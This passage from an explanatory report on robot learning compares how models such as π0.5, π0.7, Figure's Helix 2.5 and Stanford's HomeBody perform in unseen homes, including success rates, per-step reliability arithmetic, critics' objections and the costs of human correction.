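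In practice, robust classifiers are still much less accurate than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares the two on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The robust classifiers were on average 17.88 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model and 9.48 points less accurate than the median one. A substantial gap remained when the robust and ordinary models had the same architecture.

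These figures don't carry over directly to control, because a classifier receives an image once, whereas a robot can take a step, detect its foot slipping and adjust. This lets the robot distinguish cases that look identical at first, which the impossibility proof rules out for a classifier. It may be why GRAM recovered most of what robust training lost in familiar conditions. However, the robots and cars faced changes in physics, not an adversary that altered their sensor readings during the test, so we can't tell from these experiments how much a defence against such an adversary would reduce accuracy.

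Robotics has a problem similar to scarce data, because simulators give incomplete information about the real world. Training the 5-inch drone with 10% randomisation lowered its simulated speed by 7% but raised the number of gates it passed in real flight from about 10 to 46.

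## Tests of robots in places they have not seen

The robots in the previous section faced changes that their designers could describe with a few numbers, such as a heavier load or a weaker motor. Homes vary in ways that are much harder to list. A drawer may have an unusual handle, a bed may stand against a wall, and a towel may be thicker than any in training. Companies developing home robots therefore train one large policy on recordings from many places and test it somewhere new.

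### From a camera image to a movement

Most of these policies are vision-language-action models, which start from a network trained on pictures and text from the web and learn to output movements as well. Black, Brown and colleagues, in *π0.5*, describe one from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Its observation $o$ consists of camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. Given a general instruction $\ell$, such as "clean the bedroom", the model first writes a smaller task $\hat\ell$, such as "pick up the pillow". It then produces a block of movements $a$ for the smaller task:

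$$\pi(a, \hat\ell \mid o, \ell) = \pi(a \mid o, \hat\ell)\;\pi(\hat\ell \mid o, \ell)$$

The movements depend only indirectly on the original instruction, through the smaller task, so the model can use what it has learned about picking up pillows to follow many instructions.

A 300-million-parameter part of the network produces the movements. In training, it receives demonstrated movements mixed with random noise and learns to predict the difference between the noise and the movement. When controlling the robot, it starts from pure noise and subtracts a tenth of the predicted difference in each of ten rounds. If a joint's random starting value is 0.8 and the right command is 0.3, the difference is 0.5, and each round lowers the value by 0.05.

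A language model can take a minute over a move in a turn-based game, but a robot has to keep sending commands to its motors while it works. Robots running the π0.5 model receive 50 commands a second, or one every 20 milliseconds. Bukhari and colleagues timed the model at 130.5 milliseconds per decision on an H100 chip, which is too slow to compute each command separately at that rate. Instead, it produces 50 commands at once, enough for one second of movement, according to Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025).

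Working in blocks makes the robot slower to react. If someone moves the cup just after the camera takes a picture, the robot may keep reaching for the old position until the block ends. It can start computing the next block early, but it will carry out six or seven more commands before that block is ready. In that time, a hand moving at half a metre a second travels 6.5 centimetres, which is enough to miss a drawer handle. In June 2025 Physical Intelligence introduced a system designed to keep large models fast and precise despite such delays.

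The company Figure controls its humanoid robots with a slow, general network and a fast, narrow one. In its first Helix model, from February 2025, a vision-language model with about 7 billion parameters interpreted the scene and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second. A policy with 80 million parameters controlled the robot's upper body 200 times a second, according to VIPS's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)*.

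The large model outputs a list of numbers that represents the scene and the goal, and the small, fast policy turns it into movements. Figure's *Helix* describes two robots working together, where the fast policy adjusts to the partner's movements while the goal stays the same. If a towel slips, the fast policy can correct the grip with its next command, 5 milliseconds later, but correcting a robot that is holding the wrong towel requires an update from the large model, which takes up to 143 milliseconds.

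Users can also adjust how much computation a model does. *Flex-π* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model with 6 billion parameters that can predict a scene's future appearance, its three-dimensional shape and the objects in it while choosing the robot's movements. The user can switch off some or all of these predictions to save time, without retraining the model. The researchers report that it did up to two to six times as well as the best competing models on precise two-armed tasks and ran faster than π0.5. They tested it at a fixed workstation, a more controlled place than a home.

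### About a hundred training homes

Simulation is the easiest place to test whether such models still work when conditions change. In the compression studies, even the uncompressed π0.5, which was nearly perfect on the original LIBERO tasks, failed between one in 20 and one in seven of the altered tasks in LIBERO-Plus. A new home is a harder test, because the furniture, objects, lighting and floor all change at once.

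Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data. A two-armed robot on a wheeled base put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. The researchers averaged ten trials for each task in each home and gave partial credit, so moving half the dishes earned about 50%. The robot succeeded consistently, and many tasks took 2 to 5 minutes. Its scores were similar in mock kitchens and bedrooms, which the researchers then used for more detailed comparisons.

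The researchers trained versions of the model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Every version trained on the same number of distinct examples, so only the variety of locations differed. Average performance across the three tasks above and a fourth, making a bed, generally rose with the number of locations. With 104 locations, the model did about as well as a version that had also trained on recordings from the test rooms. For these tasks, training in about a hundred homes nearly closed the generalisation gap, whereas CoinRun policies needed thousands of levels.

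The likely reason is that π0.5 had learned a lot from other sources. Only 2.4% of the examples in its first training phase came from mobile robots doing household tasks. The rest came from other robots, descriptions of subtasks and labelled pictures from the web. Models trained without these other sources performed much worse, even one that had trained on recordings from the test rooms.

They also removed the sources one at a time and asked the robot to move particular objects. Physical Intelligence gives these success rates:

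| Training data | Familiar kinds of object | New kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without web pictures and text | 82% | 74% |
| Without robots in laboratories | 67% | 49% |
| Without fixed robot arms in other homes | 57% | 31% |

Pictures and text from the web made almost no difference with familiar kinds of object but a large one with new kinds, presumably because they taught the model what those objects look like. Recordings from fixed arms in other homes mattered most in both columns, even though those robots couldn't move around. (The full model did better with new kinds of object than with familiar ones, so the new objects may simply have been easier to grasp.)

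Some of the benefit of extra computation also came from training. Black and colleagues tested a version that had learned to predict smaller tasks but skipped this step while working. It ranked second to the full model, ahead of a version that used GPT-4 to choose the smaller tasks. Similarly, search helped MuZero more during training than afterwards.

Training data from a hundred homes did not prevent every failure. The robot had persistent trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and some cabinets were physically hard for it to open. Its arm sometimes blocked its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe. It also sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away.

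Physical Intelligence's π0.7 (Ai, Amin and colleagues, April 2026) has about 5 billion parameters and can take guidance from a second model, built from an image generator with 14 billion parameters. The second model generates images of what the robot's cameras should see after the next step. These images supply details that an instruction such as "open the fridge door" leaves out, like how to grip the handle. The researchers also labelled each training recording with its speed, its mistakes and a quality score from 1 to 5. The model can then learn from clumsy attempts without copying their clumsiness, because the user can ask for high quality when the robot is working.

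Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 follows open-ended instructions in kitchens and bedrooms it has never seen. It also matches more specialised models, fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, at operating an espresso machine. One robot folded a T-shirt as well as expert operators did on their first attempts at controlling it remotely, although none of the laundry recordings came from that robot. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes such combinations of old skills as "first signs" of a more general ability.

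Physical Intelligence's commercial service still relies on adaptation. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced in October that customers could upload recordings, fine-tune the latest models on them and run the results in the cloud. The company says general models substantially reduce the data and effort needed for a new environment, which is a weaker claim than saying they need none. Running a model in the cloud also adds network delay. At 50 commands a second, a delay of 60 milliseconds spans three commands.

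### Thirty rented homes

In September 2026 Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Adcock (2026), the company's founder, announced that it had rented 30 homes and that its robots had worked in them "without any new training". The previous version, Helix 02, could unload and reload a dishwasher without help, but Figure had trained it on recordings from the places where it would work.

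Park (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, describes Figure's own write-up. Figure first trained the model on Index, its dataset of human behaviour, and then trained a separate version for each of three chores on recordings from other places. It collected no data in the 30 test homes and kept the test toys, towels and bedding out of the recordings for each chore. An AI model checked for overlaps, and people reviewed the results. The robots were therefore doing chores they had trained on, in homes and with objects that were new to them.

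The robots attempted each chore 140 times. Figure gave no partial credit and counted a trial as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. For comparison, it repeated the test with models that had the same design and chore training but had never trained on Index.

| Chore | What counted as success | Time limit | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 1 minute per toy | 7 (5%) | 56 (40%) |
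| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 3 minutes per towel | 12 (9%) | 87 (62%) |
| Making a bed | Both pillows and both top corners of the duvet in place, duvet spread out | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 16 (11%) | 94 (67%) |
| All three | | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

(Figure's text gives the overall rate without Index as 9%, but 35 out of 420 is 8.3%.)

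The success rate for a whole chore depends heavily on how many steps the chore has. If the robot is equally likely to succeed with each of 14 toys, and the attempts are independent, a 40% success rate for the whole room means about 94% per toy. The 62% rate for four towels means about 89% per towel. Toys were therefore probably easier to handle than towels, even though tidying them had the lowest score. By the same calculation, training on Index raised success per toy from about 81% to 94%. To tidy the whole room nine times out of ten, the robot would need to succeed with more than 99% of toys.

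For the same reason, Figure's percentages aren't comparable with those for π0.5. A robot that puts away 13 of 14 toys would score 93% under a rule that gives partial credit, but zero under Figure's rule.

The comparison is good evidence that training on Index helps, because Figure kept everything else the same and the difference is too large to be chance. It doesn't show how much performance the robots lose in an unfamiliar home, since both versions worked only in unfamiliar ones. To measure that, Figure would need to repeat the chores in homes from the training recordings, as Black and colleagues did with their model trained on the test rooms. Figure also chose the homes, chores and objects itself. A reporter for the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark thought the videos still looked like 30 well-lit show homes (极客公园, *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化*, 2026).

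The same article describes two criticisms from other roboticists. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid robots, argued that the results prove that imitation learning doesn't generalise, because a system that generalises would work every time. That standard is too high, because a policy that had only memorised its training homes would fail almost everywhere else, and Figure reports successes in all 30 homes.

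Tony Zhao, a co-founder of the rival company Sunday Robotics, objected that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. Helix 2.5 failed 183 times, and a home may contain fragile objects, pets and children. Sunday's robot folded 778 out of 785 garments, or 99.1%. At that rate it would fold four in a row about 96% of the time, although Sunday tested it on garments rather than towels and didn't require it to put four items in a basket.

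Figure expects more data to help. It trained models on four amounts of Index data, each twice the last, and the error in predicting the robot's next action fell with each doubling. The first three results predicted the fourth very closely. But we can't infer from a smaller prediction error how many beds the robot will make. Helix 2.5 could have a smaller error on ordinary movements and still fail a trial at a rare difficult moment.

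Most of the cost of this approach is in training. 极客公园 reports that Index grows by about 35 minutes of human experience every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day, and that Figure has committed $3.5 billion to computing power. A company can spread that cost over many robots, as in the break-even example. In return, Helix 2.5 needed half as much data for each chore as Helix 02, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). The robots were still slow at some chores. In Figure's demonstration video, one tidied a room in about a minute and a half but took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

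### A general model with a library of skills

Helix and π0.5 learn movements and high-level decisions from large sets of recordings. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues at Stanford and Caltech (2026) asked whether a general vision-language model could instead control a robot by choosing from a library of ready-made skills. They used OpenAI's GPT Astra as the model and a Unitree G1 humanoid as the robot. The skills include walking to a place, picking up an object, putting it down, opening a drawer and taking something out of it.

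The robot first explores the kitchen, and Astra chooses where it goes. The robot records video, depth images and laser scans, which Astra uses to build a three-dimensional simulation of the room. A person gives the robot a task only after this. Astra chooses a skill and a target, the robot carries out the skill, and Astra uses the result to make its next decision. If a grasp fails, the skill can try again by itself, and Astra can change the plan if the grasp keeps failing.

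In one demonstration, a person asked the robot to fetch some forgotten medicine, which was out of sight in a drawer, and throw away a spoiled carton. Astra found the right drawer in the stored images, and the robot opened it, handed over the medicine and threw the carton away. In another, the robot gathered coffee bags on a kitchen island and discarded old milk and juice cartons.

Neither task required a new policy or training in that kitchen, but the robot had already explored the kitchen, so it was no longer unseen when the task began. Figure's robot generalises in a different way, starting work in a new home without mapping it first. HomeBody is closer to replanning after the dynamics change, since the skills stay the same and the robot gathers a new description of each place. If someone later moves a chair, part of the stored map will be wrong until the robot looks again. Two demonstrations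 can't establish a success rate, so we can't say whether HomeBody is more reliable than Helix 2.5.

Calling the large model only between skills keeps it out of the fast control loop. If Astra took 10 seconds over each of 20 decisions, tidying the kitchen would take more than three minutes longer, but the robot wouldn't fall over while waiting. A robot that had to wait that long for a decision couldn't catch a falling glass. Some of the skills are slow too. The project's videos show most skills at 1.25 times normal speed, but the video of the robot taking an object out of a drawer runs at 14 times and then 4 times.

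A library also limits what the robot can do. Astra may recognise that a spill needs wiping, but it can't combine walking, picking up, putting down and opening drawers into a proper wiping motion. Trying again helps when a suitable skill fails, but if there is no such skill, somebody has to add one. π0.5 learned to wipe spills from demonstrations, so it doesn't need a separate skill for that, but its training recordings also limit the movements it can make.

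Spoken instructions can be enough when the movements are familiar and only their order is new. Ai and colleagues coached π0.7 through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer one step at a time. They can then use the coaching to train a version that chooses the steps itself. Teaching a new task this way requires a few minutes of someone's attention instead of a new set of demonstrated movements.

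Another solution is to let a person take over. Owners of NEO, a home robot that the company 1X sells for $20,000 or $499 a month, can schedule a remote expert for unfamiliar or complicated tasks. In *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Salvador (2026) points out that the cost of a robot should include this supervision and the time people spend correcting its failures.

Human help after a failure can easily cost more than the computation. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) advertises a general robot model that runs in the cloud from $3 an hour, or 60 cents for a 12-minute chore. Suppose the robot fails 44% of the time, as Helix 2.5 did, and each failure takes someone paid $20 an hour five minutes to fix. The human help then costs an average of 73 cents per chore, which brings the total to $1.33. A model that cost twice as much to run but failed half as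 often would bring the total to $1.57. If each failure took 15 minutes to fix, the more reliable model would be cheaper, at $2.30 per chore instead of $2.80.

Vedder argues in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that imitation alone won't make robots reliable enough. Vedder, who also worked on π0.7, thinks it is impractical for people to keep correcting a robot's mistakes in every new task, and proposes simulating real places, training the robot in the simulation by reinforcement learning, and then returning it to the real place. HomeBody already builds a simulation of each kitchen, but uses it to reason about where things are. If robots also practised in such simulations, each new home would require extra computation before the robot started work, but the robot would make fewer mistakes afterwards.
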